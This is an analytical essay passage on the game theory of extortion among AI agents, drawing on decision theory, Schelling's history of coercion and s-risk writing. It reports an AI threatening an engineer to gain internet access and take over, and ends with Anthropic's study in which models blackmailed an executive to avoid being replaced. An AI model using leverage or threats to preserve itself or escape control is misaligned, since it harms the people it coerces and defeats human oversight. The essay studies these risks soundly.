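Now suppose nothing binds Alice. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gets her nothing, so if she cares only about her money, she won't press it. Bob can work this out, so he refuses, and Alice has no reason to make the threat. She can still bluff, and in this simple game bluffing costs her nothing. But the bluff succeeds only if Bob thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she has bound herself or would press the button anyway, perhaps out of anger.

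A reputation can partly substitute for a commitment. If pressing the button would frighten later victims into paying Alice an extra $600, she would gain by pressing it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of mafia members who earn respect by following through on threats. However, a reputation for extortion also drives away trading partners, and the essay tentatively concludes that reputational effects hurt the threatener more often than they help. Alice could also show that she is serious by carrying out part of the threat first, such as destroying a little of Bob's money.

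These methods work poorly for threats that would be carried out far in the future. In the essay's example, an AI demands that an engineer connect it to the internet. It says that if he refuses, it will look for another way to take over the world and will kill him if it succeeds. But once it had taken over, it would have nothing to gain from killing him, and it can't carry out part of the threat now. The engineer has good reason to doubt the threat unless the AI can somehow commit its later self to carrying it out.

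Alice can make the threat work without binding herself completely. Suppose she hands the button to a device that has an 11% chance of pressing it if Bob refuses. Bob then expects to lose $1,100 by refusing, so he does better to pay. A refusal now costs Alice only $55 on average, so the threat pays if the chance that Bob gives in is above about 5%, rather than 33%. A person would find it hard to prove that such a device was genuine, but an AI agent might find it easier if the target could inspect its code. The agent could then make threats at very low expected cost.

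### Baumann's three ratios

Baumann generalises the example with three ratios. The outcome is *a* if the target gives in, *b* if nothing happens, and *c* if the threatener carries out the threat. Subscript 1 marks the threatener's payoff and subscript 2 the target's.

| Ratio | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| What the threatener can gain compared with what it can lose | *r*₁ = (*a*₁ − *b*₁)/(*b*₁ − *c*₁) | 1,000/500 = 2 |
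| What giving in costs the target compared with what it saves | *r*₂ = (*b*₂ − *a*₂)/(*a*₂ − *c*₂) | 1,000/9,000 = 1/9 |
| Harm to the target compared with the cost to the threatener | *t* = (*b*₂ − *c*₂)/(*b*₁ − *c*₁) | 10,000/500 = 20 |

According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, extortion probably works well only if *r*₁ is above 1, *r*₂ is below 1 and *t* is above 1. During the Cold War, for example, neither superpower could sensibly demand money by threatening to drop a nuclear bomb. The bomb would have done enormous harm compared with the payment, so *r*₂ was small enough, but retaliation would have harmed the threatener far more than the money would have helped, so *r*₁ was too small.

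The first two ratios are the earlier thresholds in another form. Alice needs the chance that Bob gives in to be above 1/(1 + *r*₁), and Bob gains by giving in if the chance that Alice will carry out the threat is above *r*₂/(1 + *r*₂). Setting the limits at 1 therefore means that neither threshold should be above 50%. This is a reasonable rule of thumb when both sides are very unsure of each other, but 50% has no special significance, and a threatener who is certain that the target will give in can ignore the rule.

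The third ratio, *t*, is less reliable. If Alice receives exactly what Bob gives up, any threat that satisfies the first two conditions also satisfies the third. In other cases, *t* depends on how one compares the two sides' losses. Measuring Bob's losses in cents and Alice's in dollars would multiply *t* by 100 without changing *r*₁ or *r*₂. This mismatch is easy to avoid with money, but there is no obvious common unit for the value one AI places on computing capacity and the value another places on human lives.

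The ratios still help identify defences. Laws against extortion lower *r*₁ by giving the threatener more to lose. A target could also hold its wealth in a form that is useless to others. If Bob had a doctorate instead of money, Alice could threaten to press a button that would annul it and erase all memory of it, but he would have nothing she wanted to extort. A target could also hide what it cares about most, which could make the most damaging threat harder to find.

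### Counterthreats

Suppose Bob also has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 in all and leaves Bob, who can go into debt, $11,000 worse off. For the threat to be worth making, the probability that he gives in must now be above 2,500/3,500, or 5/7, instead of 1/3. Her *r*₁ falls from 2 to 0.4, and *t* falls from 20 to 4.4.

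But once Alice has destroyed Bob's money, pressing his own button costs him another $1,000 and recovers nothing, so he, like her, needs a commitment. If she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance he will retaliate, she expects to lose $1,000 if he refuses, and her threat pays only if the probability that he gives in is above 1/2. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. That may be true of humans, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of an AI unless its training gives it a similar attitude.

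A counterthreat also makes things worse if it fails to deter, raising total losses from $10,500 to $13,500. It gives Bob slightly more reason to give in, because he now loses $11,000 if both threats are carried out, so he should pay if he thinks the chance of that is above about 9%, instead of 10%. Other agents may also find it hard to tell whether someone who builds such a button is preparing to defend himself or to threaten them.

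### Refusing every threat

Bob might instead adopt a policy of never giving in. If Alice knows this before she commits herself, she expects to lose $500 by threatening him, so she leaves him alone. Bob loses nothing as long as the policy deters her.

Bob's policy of refusing can fail if Alice has committed herself before learning of it. Bob then has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000, and refusing can no longer prevent this threat, though it may discourage later ones. He could make an exception for people who committed themselves first, but that would give others a reason to commit first too, as in the commitment races described earlier. The policy can also fail if Alice misjudges him. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that he will give in when there is none, she will make the threat and then carry it out.

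A policy of refusal is least reliable against someone who demands little and threatens something terrible. Suppose Bob starts every year with $10,000 and, if people expect him to pay, receives one threat like Alice's a year. Giving in costs him $1,000 a year. Refusing costs him $10,000 in any year when someone threatens him anyway and follows through. Refusing therefore saves him money only if it prevents more than 90% of the threats. If Alice had demanded $5,000, it would only have to prevent more than half of them.

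Bob can make his policy more credible by announcing it publicly, so that breaking it would embarrass him. If the embarrassment would be as bad as losing $4,000, giving in costs him $5,000 in all, and he should give in only if he thinks the threat is more than 50% likely to be carried out. The major Western powers tried this with ransom demands by signing a G8 pledge not to pay terrorists, but according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, only the United States and Britain have kept to it. The essay supports refusal in such cases because of the circumstances, not on principle. Giving in to terrorists strengthens them and invites further demands, but a country that cares less about its international prestige may reasonably decide to pay.

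The number of people threatened also matters. Suppose Alice's button would take $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob, and she demands $100 from each. Everyone would like the others to pay, and anyone who does pay may suffer anyway if somebody else refuses. This makes it harder for Alice to collect. The essay raises the possibility that an advanced AI could protect itself by splitting into many subagents, but describes this as uncertain. If the ten people don't help one another, Alice could threaten them separately, as ransomware gangs do with their victims.

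Several extortionists might also threaten the same target, each trying to outdo the others. The target could not satisfy them all, so some would probably carry out their threats. The essay tentatively argues that such "threat auctions" would probably not work, because a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse all of them.

### What decision theories recommend

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the target should give in when a threat is already under way and nothing else can stop it. They disagree because they have different views of what it means to choose the best option.

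*Causal decision theory* recommends the action "with the best causal effect" (*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, 2023). *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed an alternative to both in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent that follows *functional decision theory* considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer, and takes into account that anyone who predicts the agent accurately is in effect working through the same procedure. The updateless agents described earlier take a similar approach.

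*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares some of these approaches using an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly has written a computer virus that would cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only after predicting that the AI will pay.

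If the virus is already out, a causal decision theorist pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless agent compares policies instead. If its policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't release it and the agent loses nothing. So it refuses, and would refuse even if it somehow saw that the virus was out.

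Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case, in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and would otherwise publish information that costs each side $1 million. Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay. A functional decision theorist refuses, even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that an agent known to pay would lose. But if the error rate is above 0.1%, functional decision theory also recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which the agent pays, which must be a misprint for 0.11%.)

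The limit is so low because the demand is tiny compared with the harm. In the stock market case, the same calculation would favour refusal as long as the researcher's error rate was below two thirds. Under functional decision theory, then, agents should refuse threats only when refusal prevents enough of them to be worth the occasional disaster, which is the same condition that applied to Bob's policy.

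Evidential decision theorists can also lose money without being threatened. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher then asks for the money if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. An AI that receives this request knows that if it pays, there is no scandal, and if it refuses, there is one. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Because it would pay, it receives the request whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Causal and functional decision theorists would refuse.

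A causal decision theorist would often want to protect itself by committing in advance to refuse, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where it wouldn't. The researcher obtains a copy of the AI's original code and will study it to decide whether to release the virus. Before the researcher decides, the AI has a chance to modify itself. A causal decision theorist reasons that modifying itself now can't affect what the copy does, so a commitment to refuse would bring no benefit and would leave it worse off if the virus came. It therefore remains open to extortion. To avoid this, the AI would have to treat its own choice and the copy's choice as the same choice, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that no one has a fully satisfactory formal account of how to do that.

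Many philosophers reject the conclusion that refusing is rational once the threat is under way. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, cites blackmail as a standard example of a situation where it would be better to be irrational. On this view, someone known to refuse blackmail would be better off, but that does not make refusing rational for someone who is already being blackmailed. According to *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a forum post that quotes his account, Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is also largely negative, and describes the dispute as between parts of the online rationality community and academic decision theorists.

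A developer may not need to settle this dispute, because both sides can agree that being the kind of agent that refuses is often useful. Even causal decision theory recommends building an AI that will refuse in the stock market case, provided the developer builds it before the researcher makes a prediction.

A more serious limitation is that both papers assume the blackmailer acts only after predicting that the target will pay. The target effectively sets its policy first, and the blackmailer responds to it. A real threatener that was also updateless could have a policy of making threats even when it predicts that the target will refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests one reason it might not. If the threatener was once equally likely to end up making or receiving a threat, and expects others to reason as it does, it might do better with a policy of never extorting anyone.

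### Why predicting each other does not settle who wins

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, based on a model by Yudkowsky, considers a baron who has had an affair with a countess. He threatens to reveal the affair unless she pays him, although exposure would hurt him as much as her.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron stays silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| **Baron reveals the affair** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |

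The baron can choose a rule for responding to the countess, such as "stay silent if she pays and reveal the affair if she doesn't". If she treats this rule as fixed, she pays, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. No other rule would give him more than 0, so he chooses blackmail. But if he treats her refusal as fixed, his best choice is to stay silent, and both get 0.

The agent that can treat the other as the one who adapts therefore wins. The two agents cannot both be right about this, and if both hold firm, each loses 100. Some readers of the post thought that the first to commit wins, but one objected that an agent's code determines its policy from the start, so there is no moment when it commits "first".

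Baumann's rule of thumb suggests that the baron's threat should fail. His *r*₁ is only 0.1 and *t* is 1, so he needs to be about 91% sure that the countess will pay. The threat works in the model because he can predict her perfectly. If payment is certain, it does not matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt him. Armstrong jokes that the baron could just as well promise to burn down his own palace.

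Letting both sides read each other's code does not settle whether a threat pays. The target might refuse, and the threatener might see this and give up, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it just as plausible that the threatener would commit to the threat and the target would see this and give in. Being better at prediction may even be a disadvantage. If an AI can perfectly predict a human who can't predict it, the AI is sure to notice the human's commitments, but the human can't verify the AI's commitments and may give them little weight.

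Perfect prediction might ensure that no one ever carries out a threat. *Research priorities for preventing threats* explains the reasoning in a footnote. If the threatener expects the target to give in, it won't have to carry out the threat, and if it expects the target to refuse, it won't make one. A reader replied that the threatener could avoid looking at the target's code and commit to making the threat regardless of the target's policy. If the target had likewise committed to refusing without looking at the threatener's code, the threatener would end up carrying out the threat. Even if the original argument were right, the target might still have to give in every time.

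### Telling extortion from trade and deterrence

An AI that refuses extortion has to recognise it. Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* makes the earlier comparison with a default more precise, where the default is what would have happened without the threat. In extortion, the threatener likes the target's surrender best, but the target prefers the default to surrendering. Carrying out the threat is worse for both sides than the default, and once the target has refused, the threatener would prefer not to carry it out. Alice's threat meets all these conditions. A seller who threatens to walk away in ordinary bargaining is not extorting the buyer, because walking away only returns the buyer to the default.

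The test works only if people agree on the default. If they don't, each side can see the other as the one making threats. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought countries were entitled to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. In a pay dispute, a union may regard the company's tradition of decent pay as the default, while managers of a shrinking business may regard staying profitable as the default.

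Another way to tell extortion from trade is to ask what the other side would do if no deal were possible. A neighbour who loves loud music and offers to turn it down for $10 would play it anyway, so he is offering a trade. If he plays it only to make people pay him to stop, he is extorting them. But this test also gives odd results. Someone who does all the housework and threatens to stop unless her flatmate does half might well have carried on if the flatmate had been certain to refuse. If so, the test counts her as an extortionist, though most people would say she is asking for fair treatment. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* raises the possibility that blackmail is not a basic concept in decision theory, just a label for behaviour that people find it useful to condemn.

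*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a practical explanation for why people condemn extortion but accept retaliation. Most people are worse off where extortion is common, whereas the prospect of retaliation can encourage cooperation. An agent that does not know whether it will make threats or receive them has reason to support measures against extortion in general. But it also has reason to leave the work to others, and an agent that expects only to make threats may not want such measures.

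It could be dangerous for an AI system to ignore either too many threats or too few. An AI that ignored every threat would also ignore threats of fines or shutdown, so nobody could deter it from causing harm. If it ignored only some kinds of threat, threateners would try to pass off their demands as ordinary bargaining. And two AIs that refused extortion but had different defaults could end up fighting, like the two AGIs with different ideas of fairness.

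*Extortion and trade negotiations* suggests that agreeing on a default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations once they know the default. For instance, the trading firm and the relief organisation could agree in advance who has to keep the flood pumps running and until when. If the firm's agent threatened to shut the pumps down before that date, it could not claim it was only declining to renew a service.

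## Why would bystanders be the ones threatened?

So far, Alice has threatened to destroy Bob's money. Suppose instead that her button destroys $10,000 of property belonging to the residents of a nearby town. Pressing it still costs her $500, and she still demands $1,000 from Bob. Bob has left the decision to an AI agent that looks after his money and treats each dollar the residents lose as a loss of *w* dollars. The agent cares about their money as much as Bob's if *w* is 1, and doesn't care about them at all if *w* is 0.

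If the agent is certain that Alice will press the button, refusing costs it 10,000*w* dollars by its own reckoning and giving in costs it $1,000, so it does better to give in whenever *w* is above 0.1. If *w* is 0, it will always refuse, and if Alice knows this, she has no reason to threaten the town. She could still threaten something else the agent values, such as Bob's money. An AI's indifference to people therefore protects it only from threats against those people.

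Suppose *w* is 0.2. Refusing then costs the agent the equivalent of $2,000, so it should give in if it believes Alice, but she can't be sure that it will. It might doubt that she has bound herself, or Bob might have told it never to pay. If there is a 20% chance that it refuses and she presses the button, each threat costs the residents $2,000 and Bob $800 on average, and Alice gains $700. The residents lose the most, although they had no say in what Alice or the agent did. As when she threatened Bob's money, Alice profits on average if the chance that the agent gives in is above 1/3, because that threshold doesn't depend on who owns the property.

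### How the residents' position differs from Bob's

The agent counts only a fifth of the residents' losses, so it may risk their property to save Bob money. Suppose that it receives one threat like Alice's a year if people expect it to pay, which costs Bob $1,000 a year. Refusing would deter 70% of the threats, but the remaining threateners would follow through, and the residents would lose an average of $3,000 a year. The agent counts that loss as only $600, which is less than the $1,000 Bob saves, so it refuses. If it counted the residents' losses in full, it would refuse only if doing so deterred more than 90% of the threats. With a *w* of 0.2, it refuses if doing so deters more than half.

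The residents cannot give in to Alice themselves. They would probably be glad to pay $1,000 to save $10,000, but Alice may want something that only Bob can give her, such as the computing capacity in the data centre dispute. They also may not know about the threat. If they knew and offered to repay Bob, his agent would be more likely to give in, but Alice would also have more reason to threaten the town again. The residents also have no part in any agreement the two sides make about how to bargain.

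Alice also has more leverage over an agent that cares more about the residents. The table shows this for different values of *w*, assuming the agent is certain that she will carry out her threat. The middle column gives the most she can get by threatening $10,000 worth of property. The last column gives the damage she has to threaten to get $1,000.

| Weight *w* | Most that Alice can demand | Damage needed to get $1,000 |
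|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | No amount is enough |
| 0.05 | $500 | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The more the agent cares about the residents (the higher *w* is), the more Alice can demand, but she can also get the same payment by threatening less damage. When the agent cares only slightly, small threats do not work and she has to make a large one. The residents may therefore be in more danger when the agent cares about them slightly than when it cares a great deal and usually pays.

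Doubt has a similar effect. If the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that Alice will press the button, she has to threaten ten times as much damage to get the same payment as she would if it were certain. This assumes that the agent's concern grows in proportion to the damage and that larger threats are no harder to believe, but either assumption could be false.

Bob could limit his losses by capping how much the agent cares about harm to the town. If the agent never counted that harm as worse than losing $800, no threat against the town could make it pay $1,000. But it would then also refuse to spend more than $800 to protect the town from an ordinary flood. To avoid this, the agent would have to distinguish harm that someone threatens from harm that simply happens, and treat the two differently.

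### Hostages and sieges

Armies have long threatened people to influence someone else. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. An army using brute force takes what it wants regardless of its opponent's wishes. The power to hurt works only by changing someone's decision, so whoever uses it must know what that person treasures, and the person must understand which behaviour will bring on the harm. A driver can make other drivers give way because they fear a crash, but Schelling remarks that this does not work against an unmanned vehicle.

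Schelling considers hostages the purest form of the power to hurt. He describes how Genghis Khan at first killed the people he defeated but later forced captives, including women, children and elderly fathers, to march in front of his army, where they would be the first to die if anyone resisted. Julius Caesar kept several hundred hostages from tribes he did not trust, which let him threaten those tribes without sending an expedition.

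A case from the Mexican–American War is closer to the example of the town. In 1847, American forces under General Scott shelled the Mexican city of Vera Cruz for 48 hours. Foreign consuls in the city then asked for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused and warned that his troops would fire on anyone who tried to get out. According to the history Schelling cites, Scott was counting on pressure from inside the city to help bring about its surrender. The neutrals were bystanders in the strict sense, since they belonged to neither side. The city did surrender, but the bombardment alone might have been enough, so the case is good evidence that a commander deliberately used civilians as leverage but weaker evidence that this worked.

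A target may respond to the threat by no longer protecting the people in danger. Schelling compares Vera Cruz with the siege of Alesia in 52 BC, when the Gauls defending the town sent out people too old or infirm to fight. Those sent out begged the Roman soldiers to take them as slaves, but Caesar posted guards to keep them out. The defenders, who no longer had to look after them, would not take them back either.

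Harm to civilians often fails to sway the people in charge. When German aircraft bombed London in 1940, Churchill worried that the residents might panic, but he saw the bombs mainly as a cause of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport and kept people from work. Schelling concludes that fear of a few casualties was never going to coerce him. In terms of the earlier example, giving in would have been far worse for Churchill than the harm was, even if he cared a great deal about the victims. Schelling also judges that strategic bombing and blockade were not enough alone to coerce the enemy in either world war in Europe.

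He makes an exception for the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. In his account, the "political target" of the Hiroshima bomb was the survivors in Tokyo, not the people it killed. The threat was that more such bombs would follow.

Schelling chose these cases to illustrate a distinction, so they don't show how often threats against civilians succeed. The historical record may also make such threats look rarer than they were, because the most successful ones never have to be carried out. Denmark suffered little damage in the Second World War by European standards, but Schelling attributes its submission to the threat of violence. If Bob's agent always gave in, the town would remain intact, and an outsider might never learn that it had been threatened.

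Alice's button destroys 20 times as much as she gives up by pressing it. That ratio is invented, but destruction often takes little effort. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling observes that anyone with a box of matches can burn down in an hour a house that took several years of labour to build. A threatener can also usually get more leverage with the same resources by threatening to cause a specific harm than by threatening to destroy or withhold something good, according to a footnote in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could bargain their way to a very good future.

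### When other agents care about the victims

Alice has less reason to threaten the town if she cares about it herself. Suppose she counts each dollar the residents lose as a loss of ten cents to herself. Pressing the button then costs her the equivalent of $1,500 instead of $500, and her threat is worth making only if Bob's agent is more than 60% likely to give in.

Other agents might also retaliate on the residents' behalf. If five of them would each make Alice lose $500 for harming the town, carrying out her threat would cost her $3,000 even if she did not care about the town. She could then expect to gain from making the threat only if Bob's agent were more than 75% likely to give in. But an agent usually loses something by retaliating, so each of the five would prefer to leave it to the others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets could pledge in advance to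 support one another. The important factor, according to the essay, is how much a target's values overlap with those of powerful agents, not how many agents hold exactly the same values.

A target might therefore deter threats by persuading others to share its values, but doing so could also give threateners more reason to aim at those values instead of at someone else's. The essay considers deterrence a weak argument for spreading one's values and leaves open whether it outweighs this drawback.

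Agents can also object to extortion in general, even if they don't care about the victims of a particular threat. This protects victims whom few powerful agents care about. But it may not protect people threatened in retaliation for an earlier wrong, because many agents regard retaliation as legitimate. An agent that cares about the victims will object to both kinds of threat.

Animals are an example of victims who may have few powerful defenders. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he refuses or gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

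Humans are better protected than animals for now, because the law in most places forbids killing humans and powerful people usually object to it. That could change if AIs held most of the power and few of them cared about humans. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare futures dominated by one AI with futures shaped by many, and suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, it has only a 10% chance of being on humanity's side. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions with other AIs. The philosophers tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with many AIs, though a long war between them could make people a "civilian casualty".

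Leverage makes their thought experiment look less reassuring. The tenth of AIs that shared human values would be the ones others could coerce by threatening people, and most of the rest would have little reason to punish anyone who made such threats. But AIs that cared about people could also protect them by threatening severe retaliation, and caring about humans wouldn't make an AI bad at this. The outcome would depend on how much power these AIs had and whether others believed they would use it.

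### Several targets and several threateners

Having several agents care about the same people does not help if the agents fail to coordinate. Suppose ten agents, each with a *w* of 0.2, all care about the town. Alice demands $100 from each and will press the button unless all ten pay. She keeps whatever she collects either way. Each agent values saving the town at $2,000, so paying $100 is worthwhile if the other nine also pay, but the money is wasted if any of them refuses.

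Each agent should therefore pay only if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that all the others will. If each of the other nine is 70% likely to pay and they decide independently, the chance that they all pay is about 4%, so the agent refuses. If the others reason the same way, nobody pays. They would all have paid if each had thought every other agent was at least 72% likely to pay.

If Alice has already committed to carrying out her threat and nobody pays, the residents lose everything, even though all ten agents cared about them, because each agent doubted that the other nine would pay. An agent might also refuse because it hopes that Alice is bluffing or will settle for the other nine payments.

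Splitting into several agents would be a better defence if those agents reliably punished anyone who threatened one of them. A threatener would then have just as much to lose but less to gain, because each agent would hold only part of the resources. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also raises the possibility that agents with similar values might do better to join together. It compares the question to whether a political movement benefits from having separate radical and moderate factions.

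Threateners who target the same people can also make one another less likely to be paid. Suppose three of them can each destroy the town's property and each demands $1,000. Paying one is useless if another destroys the property anyway. Bob's agent would have to pay $3,000 to prevent a loss that it counts as $2,000, so it does better to refuse all three. If they had threatened three different towns, it could have considered each demand separately and might have paid them all.

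The same holds if the three compete in one of the threat auctions mentioned earlier. The prospect of a refusal would deter threateners who had not yet committed themselves, but those who had would carry out their threats. The residents would be worse off than if only Alice had threatened them.

### How large could the harm be?

The calculations so far involve one town and modest sums, but people who study s-risks worry about disputes over a large share of all the resources anyone will ever control. In the simple model, the damage Alice has to threaten rises in proportion to her demand. A threatener would therefore have to threaten enormous harm if it wanted a vast amount from an agent that cared only slightly about the victims or doubted that the threat was real.

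Digital minds, meaning computer programs with experiences of their own, could make such threats feasible. Nobody has established that such minds are possible, but if they are, a threatener could create its victims instead of capturing them, and copy them as many times as its computers allowed. Forethought observes that most people in the future might care little about the welfare of digital beings, and regards this as an opportunity for trade, because a minority that did care could get the majority to treat them better for little in return. But the same difference in values could make digital minds attractive to threaten, because a threatener from the majority would lose little by hurting them. Such a threat could work even if the programs felt nothing, as long as the target believed they could suffer.

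A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* shows with simple arithmetic how a small number of carried-out threats could outweigh everything else. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of all resources go into carrying out the worst possible threats and the other 99% produce something good. If good and bad outcomes count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 without any threats. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing.

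The weight of 100 could reflect a moral view that suffering matters more than happiness, or a factual claim that the same resources can produce much more suffering than happiness. Someone who rejects both claims has less reason to be alarmed. According to Forethought, if there is a limit to how good the future can be, and good and bad outcomes can be added together without giving the bad ones much more weight, people could still achieve most of what is valuable despite a small but meaningful number of threats being carried out. On most of the other views it considers, carrying out such threats would seriously reduce the future's value and could even make it worse than extinction.

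Forethought also warns that people with good values could lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat. They may be less willing to threaten others, so they could be threatened much more often. Forethought doubts that the law would reliably solve the problem. Legal systems already forbid many kinds of extortion, but not every threat to make the world worse by someone else's standards, perhaps because such threats are hard to define objectively. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent them, even at considerable sacrifice, but admits that it has not studied the subject in much depth. It also has little public writing to draw on. Researchers are reluctant to publish because learning about such threats can sometimes make them more likely.

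Neither Forethought nor *Factors of extortion scenarios* estimates how likely an AI is to carry out a threat against bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open how likely lasting conflict between AIs is, and accept that, depending on the answer, a future with a single AI could be safer after all. One of their calculations gives at least a 92% chance that a single AI will prevail, but it uses illustrative inputs and concerns how many AIs survive, not whether they threaten people. The case for taking the risk seriously therefore rests on how bad the outcome could be and on the lack of a strong reason to dismiss the risk.

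### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst outcomes

If an AI knows exactly what people would find worst and is built to prevent it, a threatener can learn from the AI what to threaten. Yudkowsky (2017) discusses this danger in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* as part of a broader principle of AI design. He uses *hyperexistential risk* to mean a risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone, and argues that developers should keep their designs so far from any that would produce such an outcome that neither a simple error nor bad luck could turn one into the other.

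Suppose developers gave an AGI a complete and accurate description of human values, which Yudkowsky calls *V*. A single error that reversed the sign of its goal would make it pursue whatever humans most want to avoid. Even an AGI that worked perfectly might be vulnerable to extortion. The most effective threat against it would be to bring about the worst possible outcome according to *V*, so its goals would give others a reason to make that outcome more likely.

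One apparent solution is to add a harmless decoy, *W*. The AGI's goal becomes *V* + *W*, where *W* treats some meaningless event as the worst thing that could ever happen. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper bearing a particular string of characters. If the sign of the goal were reversed, the AGI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AGI would threaten to write the string. The idea closely resembles the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on surrogate goals, but the Center notes that Yudkowsky came up with it independently.

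Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail because the AGI would have a reason to remove it. People would write the string only because the AGI objects to it, so the AGI could most easily prevent this by building a successor that did not object. He suggests choosing an event that people do not care about but that would occasionally happen anyway, so that removing the decoy would not prevent it. The AGI would have to dislike the event enough to make some effort to stop it, but not so much that it neglected everything else.

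He prefers a more basic solution for early systems, which is not to give them a complete description of human values. An AGI built for limited tasks could avoid every major effect on the world except those its operators had approved, and so avoid terrible outcomes without knowing which were the worst. If it learned from labelled examples, people could label both death and anything worse than death as "bad". Reversing the sign of its goal might still lead to everyone's death, but would not direct it towards anything worse.

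Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits, so developers can't stay far from ordinary catastrophes and have to rely on preventing errors. He thinks far fewer goals would lead to outcomes worse than death, because an AI with almost any simple goal would only kill people. Developers can therefore stay well away from those outcomes, and he thinks they should, even if the chance of causing one by accident is tiny.

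Applied to extortion, the proposal would remove the incentive to threaten the worst things. If an AI regarded torturing the town's residents as no worse than killing them, a threatener would gain nothing more from it by threatening torture. The threatener could still threaten to kill them, or threaten the AI's human operators directly with the residents' torture, since the operators do see a difference. The proposal would also be hard to apply to language models, because training on human writing teaches them a great deal about what people fear most. Developers might keep that information out of a model's goals, but the model would still contain it, which is closer to the danger than Yudkowsky wanted early systems to be.

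## What have tests on existing AI systems shown?

The argument so far rests on theoretical models, history and invented numbers. For a threat like Alice's against the town to happen between AIs, one AI would have to be willing to coerce the other and to involve people outside the dispute, and the two would have to fail to reach a settlement. Researchers have tested several of these conditions separately. In none of the studies described here did an AI threaten real people to change another AI's decision. The closest example is a threat that an AI model wrote while playing the leader of an imaginary country.

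### Will a model use leverage over a person?

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for a model deliberately choosing a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic tested 16 language models from several developers. Each played Alex, an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company. Alex could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook. In a second version, Alex had no such goal and its replacement would share its priorities.

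Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model and counted the attempts at blackmail. The table gives the results for half of the models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
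| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so the pressure triggered the behaviour. But the rates depend heavily on wording and circumstances. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to almost zero when the conflicting goal was removed, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose to 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

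Anthropic designed the scenario to produce blackmail, and its researchers kept revising the prompts to make two of the company's own models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that nobody could reach the board in time, and that any successor would agree with him. An agent in that position loses almost nothing by making a threat, so by the reasoning about Alice's button, a threat is worth making even if it will probably fail. The models generally chose ethical options when these were available. The study therefore shows that many models could recognise leverage and would use it as a last resort, but it can't show how often they would do so in ordinary work.

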